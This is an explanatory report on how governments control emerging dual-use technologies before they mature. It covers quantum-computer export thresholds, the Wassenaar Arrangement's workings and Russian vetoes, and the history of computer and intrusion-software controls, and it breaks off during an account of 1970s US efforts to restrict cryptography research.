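# Controlling enabling technologies before anyone knows whether they will work

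## What does it mean to control a technology before it works?

Between May 2023 and October 2024, eleven states began to require a government licence to export quantum computers with 2,000 or more qubits, their basic hardware units. Nobody had built one that large, and the biggest processor at the time, IBM's Condor, had 1,121 qubits, according to *Export Controls as Innovation Marketing?* (Nguyen, 2025). Spain acted first, and France, the United Kingdom, Canada, Germany and the United States were among those that followed, with technical limits almost identical to Spain's. The limits also cover machines with as few as 34 qubits if their error rates are low enough.

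An export control requires a company to get its government's permission before sending certain goods, software or know-how abroad. States apply these controls to weapons and to dual-use technology, which has both civilian uses and military or other harmful ones. Usually the product already exists, so an official can examine a machine tool, for example, ask what a foreign arms factory would do with it, and decide. Governments had to decide on the quantum rules while the product was still only prototypes and forecasts.

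Technologies that attract such early rules are usually enabling technologies, whose value lies mostly in what they let people do in other fields. Encryption protects both bank transfers and military orders, and a fast computer can help design cars or warheads. Regulators care about these technologies because one product supports many capabilities, but for the same reason, controlling them affects far more people than regulators are targeting.

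A government that controls a technology early does not know whether it will work. The physics behind quantum computers is sound, but qubits lose their state at the slightest disturbance, and engineers need between 30 and 10,000 physical qubits to get one reliable one, according to Nguyen. The government also does not know what a working version will be good for. Gallagher, Rand and colleagues (2023), in *The Desirability and Feasibility of Strategic Trade Controls on Emerging Technologies*, point out that such technologies can upset nuclear deterrence and can also improve the verification of agreements. Capability uncertainty is regulators' ignorance of whether, when and how well a technology will work, and of what it will be good for.

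The effect of a control also depends on who else will have the technology. Specialists speak of foreign availability when the target can get a comparable item from a supplier that the control does not reach. A licence rule is effective on a machine that only domestic firms can make, but if firms in five countries sell the machine, the rule mostly sends the domestic firms' customers elsewhere. When a technology is not yet on sale anywhere, officials must guess where the suppliers will be.

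### The tools

The main tool is the control list, which names the goods, software and know-how that need a licence for export. Each entry describes an item by its technical features, usually with a threshold, a number above or below which the entry applies. The American list gives every entry a code, such as 4A906 for quantum computers, 4D906 for the related software and 4E906 for the knowledge needed to develop or make them. These three codes come from *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024), a rule by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs most American controls on dual-use goods.

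An exporter of a listed item must apply for a licence, and officials follow a review policy in deciding the application. Under the 2024 rule, they presume approval for exports to a group of close partner countries. For two other groups, which include China and Russia, they presume denial, and the applicant has to overcome that presumption. Everywhere else they decide case by case, weighing the risk that the export would add to the military potential of a country in the denial groups or destabilise the region. A presumption of denial comes close to a prohibition in practice. RUSI, a London defence think tank, gives the example of a dilution refrigerator, which cools quantum chips to near absolute zero. An American supplier who wants to sell one to a Chinese research group must apply for a licence and can expect a refusal.

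To list a technology, regulators need to know which technical feature matters. They don't need to know this for an end-user list, which names buyers. The American version is the Entity List of foreign organisations to which exports need a licence, and in May 2024 it gained 37 Chinese quantum companies and research institutions. A committee chaired by the Commerce Department decides on changes to the list, with members from the State, Defense and Energy Departments and, where appropriate, the Treasury, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions and Revisions of Entities to the Entity List* (2024). The committee can add a name by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one or change its terms, according to a Bureau rule of December 2024. The weakness of end-user lists is that buyers can change their names or hide behind front companies.

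*Export Control and Emerging Technology Control in an Era of Strategic Competition* (Stewart, 2022) describes a related instrument, the end-use control, which lets a state stop the sale of an item that is on no control list if the buyer intends a military or weapons use. Few countries had an end-use control for military uses when Stewart wrote, and Britain had none that it could apply to China until December 2021.

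People also carry know-how with them. American law treats sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's country, called a deemed export. This may be the most applicable control for a technology that does not yet work, since there is little finished hardware to stop at the border. Nguyen argues that the quantum controls serve mainly to regulate knowledge. But more than half of American degrees in quantum-related subjects go to temporary residents, so a strict rule would have cut laboratories off from their own staff and students. The Bureau therefore issued a general licence that lets most people from the denial-group countries work with American quantum technology, subject to annual reporting, and asked the public what would happen if it withdrew that licence. According to the American Institute of Physics, it also asked for ways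 to meet the security concern without deemed-export licences. Similarly, since 2021 the European Union's definition of technical assistance has included help to a foreign resident who is temporarily in the EU, which can include teaching on a university course.

Two more tools apply to people within the country. A secrecy order forbids an inventor to disclose an invention. In the United States, the patent office issues these orders on the advice of defence agencies and withholds the patent while they last. Screening duties require sellers to check who their customers are and what they are ordering. A company that makes DNA to order, for instance, can compare the sequence a customer wants with those of dangerous pathogens. Screening suits products whose danger depends on the order, because no single threshold would separate harmless orders from dangerous ones.

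### Who decides

Each state licenses its own exports, so a foreign competitor may fill an order that one state refuses. States therefore coordinate through four multilateral regimes. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, the Missile Technology Control Regime and the Australia Group (for chemical and biological weapons) cover weapons of mass destruction and the means of delivering them. The Wassenaar Arrangement, with 42 members, covers conventional arms and dual-use goods, including most of the technologies that governments now call "emerging".

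The Wassenaar Arrangement's predecessor was CoCom, a committee through which the NATO allies and later Japan coordinated their embargo on communist countries from 1949 to 1994. Issues in Science and Technology's *Change and Continuity in US Export Control Policy*, an essay by John Krige and Mario Daniels, describes a dispute among the allies in the early 1980s, when the Reagan administration imposed controls on British, French and West German firms to make them break contracts for a Soviet gas pipeline. The European governments resisted, and Washington backed down. Still, CoCom's members agreed on whom they were guarding against, whereas the Wassenaar Arrangement included Russia. According to NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement*, the 17 CoCom states began negotiating a successor in November 1993 and kept their existing restrictions in the meantime.

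Wassenaar is not a binding treaty. Its members agree on common lists, and each government then writes the changes into its own law. Any change needs consensus, so every member has a veto. This worked tolerably until Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. The European Commission's *White Paper on Export Controls* (2024) cites reports that Russia has since blocked important controls on emerging technologies. Because the talks are confidential, the Commission relied on congressional testimony and think-tank papers. *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), states as fact that a Russian veto stopped several additions. The EU's common list largely copies what Wassenaar and the other export control regimes agree, so the blocked entries could not reach the EU list by the normal route either.

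To get around this, states that had discussed an item at Wassenaar each enacted the draft entry as national law, with matching technical text. This is most likely why the quantum limits are the same in Spain and Canada, and why physicists, who had not seen the talks, found the limits mysterious. There was a precedent in the response to the invasion, when, as Stewart notes, more than 30 countries committed to similar controls on Russia without going through any regime.

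The 2024 American rule then gave other governments a reason to adopt equivalent controls, because it lets exporters ship the new items without a licence to countries that have done so. In the EU, the 2021 dual-use regulation allows a member state to list an item on its own, and allows other member states to apply that listing to their own exporters. Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026) reports the latest compilation of these lists, published in July 2026.

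The Commission disliked the result because goods that needed a licence in one member state might be exported without one from another. Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list* names seven states with national lists and notes that these can differ in language, legal form and coverage. In 2025 the Commission responded by expanding the common list. According to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* of 8 September 2025, all the member states had by May accepted commitments, as Wassenaar members, to control additional items, and the Commission added these to the common list although Wassenaar as a whole had not adopted them. It did the same in 2026. That update covers some advanced computing chips and chipmaking equipment, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026), and took effect on 20 November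 2026, according to AEB's *Check your material master* (2026).

The Wassenaar Arrangement still makes less contentious changes to its controls. Its *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) lists updated entries for lasers, cameras and parachutes, and the removal of certain temperature sensors that members no longer think militarily significant. WorldECR's *US, allies explore Russia’s exclusion from Wassenaar export control regime* (2024) describes talk among some governments of a "Wassenaar minus one", which would exclude Russia.

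Countries can adopt matching national controls faster than they can reach consensus, and Russia cannot block them. But these controls reach only the states that choose to adopt them, so foreign availability remains a problem. Proposals may also get less scrutiny from a group of like-minded states. When 42 governments had to agree, a proposal had to survive questions from states with no part in the proposer's rivalries, which was a rough test of whether the item mattered.

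### The Collingridge dilemma

A government with all these tools must still choose when to use them. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change its course easily but cannot foresee its effects well enough to know what to change. By the time the effects are clear, firms, investments and habits have grown up around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

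Gallagher and colleagues found much the same in trade controls, although they add that early research is hard to monitor even where it is otherwise easier to control. Their report rates five technologies by whether denying them to others would be feasible and whether it would be desirable. Quantum computing and computer vision illustrate the dilemma. Quantum computing was rated controllable to some extent and for a limited period, because of the American lead and restricted access to key materials, but its security risk was not clear enough to win over the companies and governments whose cooperation a control needs. With computer vision, software that interprets images, people could point to harms they wanted to prevent, but the software had already spread too widely. Hypersonic technology was the only one for which denial was rated both feasible and desirable, and only if the aim was to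 limit the number of countries that have it. The ratings, which Gallagher and colleagues call subjective, are meant for American security officials. Spain had listed quantum computers a month before the report appeared, and ten more states followed. Governments were evidently willing to act without the agreement on danger that Gallagher and colleagues thought necessary.

Collingridge was writing about how a society steers its own technology, whereas a state that imposes an export control is trying to steer someone else's, and has less time to do so. The state has leverage over its target only while the target depends on its suppliers, and that dependence can end before anyone has learned what the technology does. The control may itself shorten that dependence by giving the target a reason to find other suppliers or become one. Whether this favours acting early or waiting depends on how long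 the target would have relied on those suppliers without the control.

### Success, substitution and backfire

No one can judge a control without knowing its aim, and aims differ. From the 1970s, the main goal of the American system was to stay at least one generation ahead of competitors and enemies in militarily important technology, according to the essay in Issues in Science and Technology. Stewart emphasizes a more modest aim, that a state should be able to see worrying transfers coming, even if it then approves them. Nguyen suggests that the quantum rules work partly as "innovation marketing", a signal that a state has quantum ambitions and is ready to protect them. The governments cited military applications, and Nguyen infers the marketing motive from the way people talk about quantum technology. If Nguyen is right, a rule could satisfy the governments that made it even if it delayed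 no one.

A control meant to deny a target some capability succeeds if it delays the capability, raises its cost or makes it worse by enough to matter. It may fail because the target buys the listed item elsewhere or smuggles it, or because the capability never depended on that item.

Domestic substitution, in which the target makes its own version of the restricted item, can happen whether a control succeeds or backfires. If the homemade version arrives five years late and runs at half the speed, the control has caused a delay, which may be all the government wanted. A control backfires when it leaves the state that imposed it worse off, judged by the control's own aim, than no control would have. If the aim was military and the military lead held, lost export sales do not amount to backfire. The control would backfire if the lost revenue had paid for the research that kept the exporters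 ahead, or if the control gave the target's own firms a protected home market in which they grew strong enough to overtake the exporters.

Judging whether a control succeeded, failed or backfired requires a comparison with a world in which the control did not exist, and nobody can observe that world. Three weeks after the United States added 37 Chinese quantum organisations to its Entity List, a Chinese team under a US-trained scientist announced the largest computation yet with trapped-ion qubits. The experiment must have been under way long before the listing, so the timing of the announcement is almost no evidence of the control's effect. The same problem applies to domestic substitution in China generally. Chinese five-year plans already aimed to bring strategic technologies home, as Stewart notes, so a Chinese product that appears after a control might have appeared without it.

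Analysts use indirect comparisons, such as the target's progress before and after the control, or its progress in a similar technology that stayed unrestricted. These comparisons can mislead. Buyers who expect a control stock up, so imports jump before the rule and drop after it, and the drop overstates the control's effect. Gallagher and colleagues, reviewing decades of attempts to keep weapons technology from spreading, conclude that denial "slowed but rarely stopped" determined states and also spurred them to develop their own. The same control can do both. But judging whether a control slowed a programme requires an estimate of how fast the programme would otherwise have gone, and such estimates are least reliable for technologies with no track record. If no company exports a 2,000-qubit computer to China for a year, the trade figures would be the same whether the licence rule had worked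 or there had been no such computer to sell.

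## How do regulators draw a line around something that hardly exists?

Customs officers cannot enforce a ban on "computers that would help design a warhead", because a computer's casing and manual don't show whether it would. They need a list entry that someone can check a machine against, and officials have to write it before the machine reaches the border. In *Technological Ambiguity & the Wassenaar Arrangement*, Evans (2009) identifies three assumptions behind international export controls: that governments can know whom to guard against, control transfers, and define the items. The last assumption is shaky for a technology that exists mainly in laboratories.

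### From a feared use to a number

Officials usually begin with a use they fear. In the 1990s, one fear was that a hostile state would make advanced chips for its radars and missiles. Chipmakers need lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon with light, so governments put these machines on their control lists.

Older lithography machines were little cause for worry, and an official cannot measure how much a given machine would help a missile programme. The official therefore needs a proxy, a measurable feature that stands in for the capability. For lithography the proxy was the smallest feature the machine can print. Even that depends partly on the skill of the people running the machine, so the list-makers settled on a formula that uses only its specifications:

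smallest feature = K × wavelength of the light ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens takes in, and K was a constant, set at 0.7 in the 1990s. For a machine with 365-nanometre light and an aperture of 0.6, the formula gives 0.7 × 365 ÷ 0.6, or about 0.43 microns.

Regulators then have to choose the limit. Until 1999 it was 0.7 microns. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (1999) relaxed it to 0.5, in line with a change that Wassenaar members had agreed. (The agency became the Bureau of Industry and Security in 2002.) The machine above still needed a licence. A machine with an aperture of 0.45, which works out at 0.57 microns, no longer needed one, but only because the same rule lowered a separate limit on wavelength from 400 to 350 nanometres.

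*Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a study of computer export controls for the US government, proposed a way to set thresholds that also applies to other technologies. A threshold should fall between the best performance the target can get whatever the controlling states do, because the machines are too common or too easy to assemble, and the lowest performance that the feared use requires. Once the target can get the performance it needs despite the controls, no threshold works, and the control only costs exporters sales.

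To set a performance threshold, regulators need to know what is already widely available and what level would be dangerous. When a technology barely exists, the available level is close to zero, so almost any threshold looks enforceable, and the dangerous level has to be estimated from theory. Governments were in this position when they set qubit limits for quantum computers. They had more to go on with other common proxies, such as encryption key length or, for AI chips, the speed measure called total processing performance.

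Officials also have to test a draft entry against what is already for sale. Rand, Boyce and Viski (2020), in *Emerging Technologies and Trade Controls*, did this by mapping the companies, universities and institutes working on three technologies around the world. They found many positioning, navigation and timing products already on open sale, but judged controls feasible for newer methods using cold atoms or nuclear magnetic resonance, which needed extreme hardware and came from a small number of countries. They thought computer vision was probably unsuitable for control, much as Gallagher and colleagues did later. A map like this shows only current suppliers, so it also goes out of date.

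When governments skip this test, their own exporters can lose sales. In 1999 the United States began to treat commercial satellites as munitions, while other countries kept licensing them as dual-use goods. *Prepared Statement of Jeremy Pelter* (Pelter, 2021), testimony by the Bureau's acting head to a congressional commission, cites the Bureau's studies of what followed. The American share of world satellite manufacturing revenue fell from 63 percent in 1996–98 to 41 percent in 2002–05, and companies attributed lost sales of $588 million a year to the rules in 2003–06. The companies had an interest in blaming the rules, and other factors may have contributed to the fall, but the studies also report that foreign customers designed American parts out of their products.

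Finally, officials need a plan for revising the entry. Wassenaar Arrangement members review their lists regularly, and the *Control Lists* include changes agreed as recently as December 2025. A single revision can change many entries. The 1999 revision raised the limit for one class of digital chips from 300 logic gates to 3,000 and doubled the limit for digital video recorders. It also removed whole entries, including several for telecommunications equipment that used lasers or digital techniques, and added entries for silicon carbide wafers and a type of layered silicon.

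### The written criteria

The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Best Practice Documents* (2018) include the test members use to decide which dual-use items to control. An item must be a major or key element in a country's own development, production, use or improvement of military capabilities. Members then weigh whether it is available outside the member states, whether they can control its export effectively, whether they can specify it clearly and objectively, and whether another regime already covers it. They agreed the first version of the test in 1994, while still negotiating the Arrangement, and amended it in 2004 and 2005.

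Items of greater concern also go on two shorter lists. The Sensitive List covers key elements of advanced conventional weapons capabilities whose spread would significantly undermine the Arrangement's aims, and the Very Sensitive List covers elements essential to the most advanced capabilities. Members keep ordinary commercial materials and components off the Sensitive List and set thresholds case by case.

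A new technology fits the general criteria poorly. Regulators can only guess at its foreign availability, and they can hardly write a clear and objective specification when nobody knows what form it will finally take. But the same collection of documents includes a list of questions to help exporters spot suspicious orders, and the first is whether the product is still in development or has few customers at home. The immaturity that makes a product hard to list is therefore also a reason for companies to be cautious about selling it.

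American law has a separate procedure for technologies at this stage. Section 1758 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which now forms section 4817 of the U.S. Code's *Title 50*, orders the President to run a permanent process across government departments to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security. Foundational technologies are mature ones already in production. The officials involved must take three things into account:

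- how the technology is developing in foreign countries
- what effect a control may have on its development in the United States
- how effective a control would be at limiting its spread abroad

They must also give the public notice and a chance to comment.

The second consideration has no counterpart in the Wassenaar criteria. By including it, Congress accepted that a control could harm the technology at home and gave officials a reason to leave a dangerous technology off the list. "Essential" is a stricter standard than Wassenaar's "major or key". The statute does not rank the three considerations, so two departments can apply all of them honestly and disagree.

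When a technology is identified under section 1758, the Commerce Department must, with some exceptions, require a licence for exporting it to any country under an American arms embargo, which includes China. The technology also automatically becomes a "critical technology" for the committee that screens foreign investment. The State Department must propose it to the relevant international regime, and if the regime has not adopted it after three years, the responsible agency can decide whether the United States should keep its control alone. A vague entry would therefore cause trouble in export licensing, investment screening and international negotiations, which gives officials a reason to be slow.

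Neither set of criteria mentions how mature a technology should be, but the Bureau of Industry and Security has since considered this in practice. According to *Emerging Technology Division*, the Bureau's description of the unit that does this work, staff assess a technology's maturity, American leadership in it, its supply chain and its foreign availability.

### Guarding know-how

The idea of controlling knowledge as well as products goes back largely to a February 1976 report by a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon. The task force, chaired by J. Fred Bucy of the chipmaker Texas Instruments, thought the control system paid too much attention to finished goods. A country that learns to design and manufacture jet engines gains more than one that only buys them, because it can go on producing and improving them. The Bucy report therefore recommended concentrating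 on design and manufacturing know-how, the key equipment that goes with it, and the ways of transferring it that involve the most teaching, such as building a complete factory for a customer and training its staff.

The report also distinguished evolutionary from revolutionary advances. It advised the government to deny a technology that would be revolutionary for the country receiving it, and to be more willing to approve one that would only improve on what that country could already do. The same item might therefore be harmless to one buyer and decisive for another. This was sensible advice about lead time, but officials have no standard measure of how much an engineer has taught a customer, as they do for the speed of a computer.

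Congress adopted much of this approach in the Export Administration Act of 1979 and told the Defense Department to compile a list of militarily critical technologies. The department asked experts in each field which technologies mattered, and experts tend to consider much of their own field important. The Militarily Critical Technologies List grew to several hundred pages and was hard to turn into entries that a licensing officer could apply. Congress's audit office reported in 2006 that the list rarely informed export control decisions, and in 2013 that the department had stopped updating it. The list did not meet the test of clear and objective specification, although many of its items may well have been important.

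### Fourteen categories

The Bureau of Industry and Security met the same difficulty when it began to carry out section 1758. In November 2018, its *Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies* (2018) put 14 broad categories, from hypersonics to logistics, out for public comment. The artificial intelligence category alone had eleven examples, among them game playing, machine translation and expert systems, which were already a commercial product in the 1980s. The Bureau wanted advice on how to define an emerging technology, how to find the important ones within each category, and how mature a technology should be before a control was worth considering. It said it did not intend to extend its jurisdiction to basic research that was outside its rules.

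By September 2021, according to Pelter, the process had identified 37 emerging technologies, and four rules published in 2019 and 2020 had added all of them to the control list. Each item was narrow, and some fell outside the 14 categories. Many did not come from the consultation. The first of the four rules, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Certain New Controls on Emerging Technologies* (2019), put into American law some entries that Wassenaar members had agreed in 2018. One of these covered discrete microwave transistors, according to Learn Export Compliance's *BIS Announces Roll Out of New Regulations on Emerging Technologies* (2019).

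The January 2020 rule on artificial intelligence shows how narrow the entries were. It covered software for training a neural network to analyse satellite and aerial imagery, and only if the software had a set of features, including a graphical interface for picking out examples of an object and a way to even out differences in scale, colour and rotation. A program that did the same job without the interface was not covered.

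Later rules followed the same pattern. One by the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) covered four technologies: two materials for the wafers on which chips are built, design software for chips with one particular transistor structure, and a method of combustion. Wassenaar members had agreed all four in December 2021. Torres Trade Law's *BIS's New Approach to Identifying "Emerging and Foundational Technologies"* (2022) gives other examples, such as software for machines that assemble DNA and surveillance software for law enforcement. Matching the published rules to the original categories gives a rough count:

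| Category in 2018 | What the Bureau later listed | When |
|---|---|---|
| Biotechnology | Software for DNA assemblers; certain laboratory equipment | 2021; 2025 |
| Artificial intelligence | Software that trains a neural network to analyse satellite and aerial imagery | 2020 |
| Microprocessors | Design software for chips with one transistor structure | 2022 |
| Quantum technology | Quantum computers and related items | 2024 |
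| Additive manufacturing | Certain 3D-printing items | 2024 |
| Advanced materials | Gallium oxide and diamond wafer materials | 2022 |
| Advanced surveillance | Surveillance software for law enforcement | 2019–20 |

On a generous reading, these rules cover seven of the 14 categories, or eight if the combustion method counts towards hypersonic propulsion. Logistics, robotics and data analytics have no obvious match. In October 2021, three years after the first consultation, the Bureau began another on brain-computer interfaces, one of the original categories (Visual Compliance, *Request for Comments Concerning the Imposition of Export Controls*, 2021). The broadest control in any of the categories, the October 2022 rule on AI chips, did not come out of the 2018 consultation.

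Members of Congress found the pace too slow. According to Torres Trade Law, a congressional commission accused the Bureau in a 2021 report of failing to carry out its responsibilities, and ten Republican senators wrote a letter calling for faster action on AI, quantum computing and other fields. The Bureau had by then identified no "foundational" technologies. In May 2022 it announced that it would stop distinguishing foundational technologies from emerging ones and call both "Section 1758 technologies". Representative Michael McCaul called this a blatant attempt to avoid the Bureau's legal duty.

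The Bureau replied that the task is difficult. Pelter told the commission that the people who know about cutting-edge research often work in agencies with no part in export controls, that officials cannot tell which lines of research will lead to a breakthrough, and that the United States is only one of several leading countries in many of the fields. His successors had the same trouble. According to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS 'Having Trouble' Identifying Specific Emerging Tech, Official Says* (2022), the senior official Thea Kendler said that the suggestions she received were too broad. The lack of staff growth probably made the task harder. GAO, the audit office that had criticised the Pentagon's list, found in *Export Controls* (2025) that the part of the Bureau that writes rules and reviews licences had 217 positions in 2013 and 218 in 2024.

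The critics were right that the results were meagre, but the three statutory considerations favour narrow entries. A control on machine translation, for example, would fail because the technology is available abroad, and it would hurt American companies. The consultation could not supply a technical feature that separated the dangerous part of a category from the rest. Some of the most substantial additions came in September 2024, when the Bureau of Industry and Security listed quantum, chip and 3D-printing items together. Partner governments had already adopted matching text by then, so the Bureau had a specification and some assurance about foreign supply.

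Little has followed. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2025 has two sentences on identifying critical and emerging technologies, names none, and says new controls are coming. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls* (2026), a law firm's review, describes the Bureau as relatively inactive through June 2026 but reports signs of more rules to come.

### Limits that age

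A limit on computing speed goes out of date as ordinary computers get faster. From 1991 CoCom, and later Wassenaar, measured computers by their composite theoretical performance, in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Engineers could calculate this without running a program. They took the most operations each processor could perform per second, adjusted for the length of the numbers (full weight for 64 bits, two-thirds for 32), and added the results together, usually with a reduction for multiple processors.

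American rules first defined a supercomputer as a machine of 195 MTOPS or more, and by 1994 as one of 1,500. From 1996 the Clinton administration sorted countries into four tiers. Civilian buyers in the third tier, which included China, Russia, India and Israel, could get computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS without a licence, and military buyers up to 2,000. The government then raised the civilian limit to:

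- 12,300 MTOPS in 1999
- 20,000 and then 28,000 in 2000
- 85,000 in January 2001
- 190,000 in January 2002

This was a 27-fold increase in six years, or a doubling about every 15 months, roughly as fast as the chips were improving.

A moving limit can still work, since it keeps the targeted country some distance behind the best machines. But this one moved late, and Congress had slowed it further in 1997 by requiring exporters to notify the government before selling third-tier countries any computer above 2,000 MTOPS, and by making the President wait 180 days before raising that level. In 1999 Apple mocked the delay in a television advertisement that presented its new desktop computer, the Power Mac G4, as a machine the government classed as a weapon.

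The measure also rated single machines, while engineers were learning to link many cheap ones together. In 2000, Congress's audit office concluded that the system was ineffective because it could not stop a country from building a cluster out of computers that needed no licence. In the terms of Goodman and his colleagues, a determined buyer could by then reach enough performance without a licence for many of the uses that worried officials.

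In 2006 the Bureau replaced MTOPS with adjusted peak performance, following a change at Wassenaar. The new measure counts only operations on numbers of 64 bits or more. Each processor's peak rate is multiplied by 0.9 if it is a vector processor (a type built for scientific calculation) or by 0.3 if it is not, and the results are added up. The new limit was 0.75 weighted teraflops. An ordinary processor of the time might perform four such operations per cycle at 2.5 billion cycles a second, or 10 billion operations a second. Multiplied by 0.3, that is 0.003 weighted teraflops, so a computer needed 250 of these processors to reach the limit.

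The weights favoured ordinary commercial machines and focused controls on specialised ones, which suited the computers of 2006. But the measure does not count arithmetic on shorter numbers, which engineers later used for most AI training. The American regulators who wrote the 2022 AI chip rules therefore needed yet another metric.

### Entries that name the wrong thing

Some entries have no numerical threshold that regulators could raise. Since the 1990s the Wassenaar list has included "neural computers" and "optical computers", and a separate entry has covered chips described simply as neural network integrated circuits. The list defines a neural computer as a device designed to imitate neurons, with hardware that can change the strength and number of its internal connections based on earlier data. An optical computer must represent data with light and use optical devices for its logic.

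These were reasonable guesses at the time. Researchers hoped to build brain-like machines for tasks such as recognising targets, and Intel had introduced a chip with analogue neural circuits in 1989. List-makers started from a likely military use and described the hardware people then expected to be used for it.

Neural networks did become important, but mostly as software. From about 2012 researchers trained them on graphics processors, general-purpose arithmetic chips first sold for video games. These chips don't imitate neurons in hardware, so they don't fit the definition of a neural computer. The entry for neural network chips, by contrast, set no performance limit, and its literal wording could cover the small accelerators now built into ordinary phones.

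The Bureau's 2018 consultation is good evidence that the old entries had missed the technology they were meant to control. It listed neural networks and "AI chipsets" among the technologies not yet specifically controlled, more than twenty years after the word "neural" first appeared on the list. When the United States restricted AI chips in October 2022, it wrote a new entry based on speed, which made the older one largely redundant.

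Old entries like these survive partly because they burden almost no one. No company was selling neural computers in the listed sense, so exporters had no reason to lobby for the entry's removal and officials had no reason to devote a negotiating round to it. But such an entry can lead a government to believe it has covered a field when the field has moved to technology the entry doesn't describe. Officials can reduce this risk by describing what a device does instead of how it is built, although that is harder when nobody has yet measured the technology's performance.

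### Entries that catch the wrong people

In December 2013 Wassenaar members added an entry on "intrusion software". They were worried that companies such as Gamma, which made the FinFisher spyware, and Hacking Team in Milan were selling governments tools for breaking into phones and computers. Some of those governments used the tools against dissidents and journalists.

The entry defined intrusion software as software that evades monitoring tools or defeats a device's protections, and that either extracts or alters data or makes a program run instructions from outside. The control applied to systems and software for creating, operating, delivering or communicating with intrusion software, and to the technology for developing it, but not to intrusion software itself. The drafters meant this exclusion to protect people with infected computers, who might otherwise have been exporting controlled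 software whenever they sent a sample abroad.

Security researchers objected that the definition also covered their work. Researchers often show that a flaw is real by writing an exploit, code that takes advantage of the flaw, and an exploit does almost exactly what the definition describes. Penetration testers, whom companies hire to attack their systems, use tools that generate and deliver such code. Explaining a flaw to the product's foreign manufacturer could count as exporting technology for developing intrusion software. Discussing it with a foreign colleague in the same office could be a deemed export.

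The argument became public in May 2015, when the Bureau proposed an American version without exemptions for this kind of work. The Bureau received more than 200 comments, most of them critical. Google said it might need thousands, or even tens of thousands, of licences to keep finding and reporting flaws. HP withdrew from running a hacking contest in Japan that year, citing the legal complexity of moving the exploits across borders. The Bureau shelved the proposal, and the United States went back to Wassenaar to renegotiate.

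Members agreed the main changes in December 2017. They narrowed the software entry to tools that create, deliver, or command and control intrusion software. They also exempted technology that people exchange to respond to a cyber incident or for "vulnerability disclosure", which means reporting a flaw to those responsible for fixing it. The revised text separated attackers from defenders by the purpose of the exchange rather than by a better technical description, because both use the same techniques. The American version, which added a licence exception for many cybersecurity exports, took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original entry.

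European governments had applied the first text from the end of 2014, so the companies it was meant to control did need licences. Italy gave Hacking Team a single licence covering many countries, then withdrew it in 2016 after leaked company emails revealed its customers.

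## What happened when the United States restricted cryptography?

American officials tried to restrict strong encryption for about 25 years, starting in the mid-1970s, when it was an academic idea with almost no market. They largely gave up in January 2000, when they let companies export it in ordinary retail products.

Before the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange secret messages had to share a key in advance, for example by sending a courier. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published a way for strangers to agree on a key over an open line. Their paper founded public-key cryptography, in which anyone can encrypt a message with a published key but only the holder of the matching private key can read it. The technique now protects billions of online transactions, which did not exist in 1976, though a large enough quantum computer could break it.

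The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, considered the technique classified. Cryptographers at its British counterpart, GCHQ, had discovered it a few years earlier and called it "non-secret encryption", according to the Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*. They kept it secret, but academics still came up with the same idea.

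### Controlling the research

In July 1977, as the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers prepared a symposium that included papers on the new methods, a member named Joseph Meyer wrote to warn that the authors and the institute might face prosecution under the Arms Export Control Act. American law classed cryptography as a munition, so an engineer who described it to foreigners might need a licence. Meyer gave only a home address but worked for the NSA, according to Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*. The institute went ahead, although professors presented some of their graduate students' papers so that the universities would back them legally. The government took no action. The NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, denied that the agency had tried to suppress the work, and a Senate committee found that Meyer had acted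 on his own.

Patent secrecy orders had more force than a letter. In October 1977 the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee applied, through a foundation, for a patent on an encryption device invented by George Davida, a computer scientist there. Six months later the Patent Office ordered Davida not to disclose the device's principles to anyone except federal agents, or risk a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. The office gave no reasons, no end date and no way to appeal. Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order for a cheap voice scrambler that they planned to sell. Inman had decided to "err on the side of national security" in the scrambler case, according to a declassified NSA history that Schneier (2021) pointed to in *newly unclassified nsa document on cryptography in the 1970s*. Both cases caused an uproar in the press. The office withdrew Davida's order in June 1978 and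 the scrambler order in October.

The NSA also had some influence over research money. From 1977 the National Science Foundation, which funded much of the academic work, sent cryptography proposals to the NSA for review, on the understanding that the foundation would disregard unexplained objections. In the summer of 1980 the NSA objected to proposals by Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, two of the three inventors of RSA, the first widely used public-key system. The NSA argued that publishing the probable results would seriously harm national security, and suggested that both men talk to it about funding instead. The foundation funded them anyway, but required Adleman to withhold for up to 60 days any result that might need classification, while officials reviewed it. Rivest's university, MIT, objected to this language and negotiated a different version.

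According to Diffie and Landau (2002), the NSA wanted the kind of control over cryptography that the Energy Department claimed over atomic energy, where information can be secret from the moment someone thinks of it. It hoped that the Public Cryptography Study Group, set up in 1980, would recommend legal restraints. The group had nine members, including the NSA's general counsel. They rejected compulsory review of papers, partly because they had no security clearances and felt unable to judge how much secrecy was necessary. Instead, they proposed that the NSA invite authors to send it their manuscripts when they submitted them to journals. Authors could ignore the NSA's advice. One member, Davida, dissented. He thought that nobody could reliably separate basic research from knowledge that applied to real systems, and that a voluntary scheme would be a first step towards a compulsory one.

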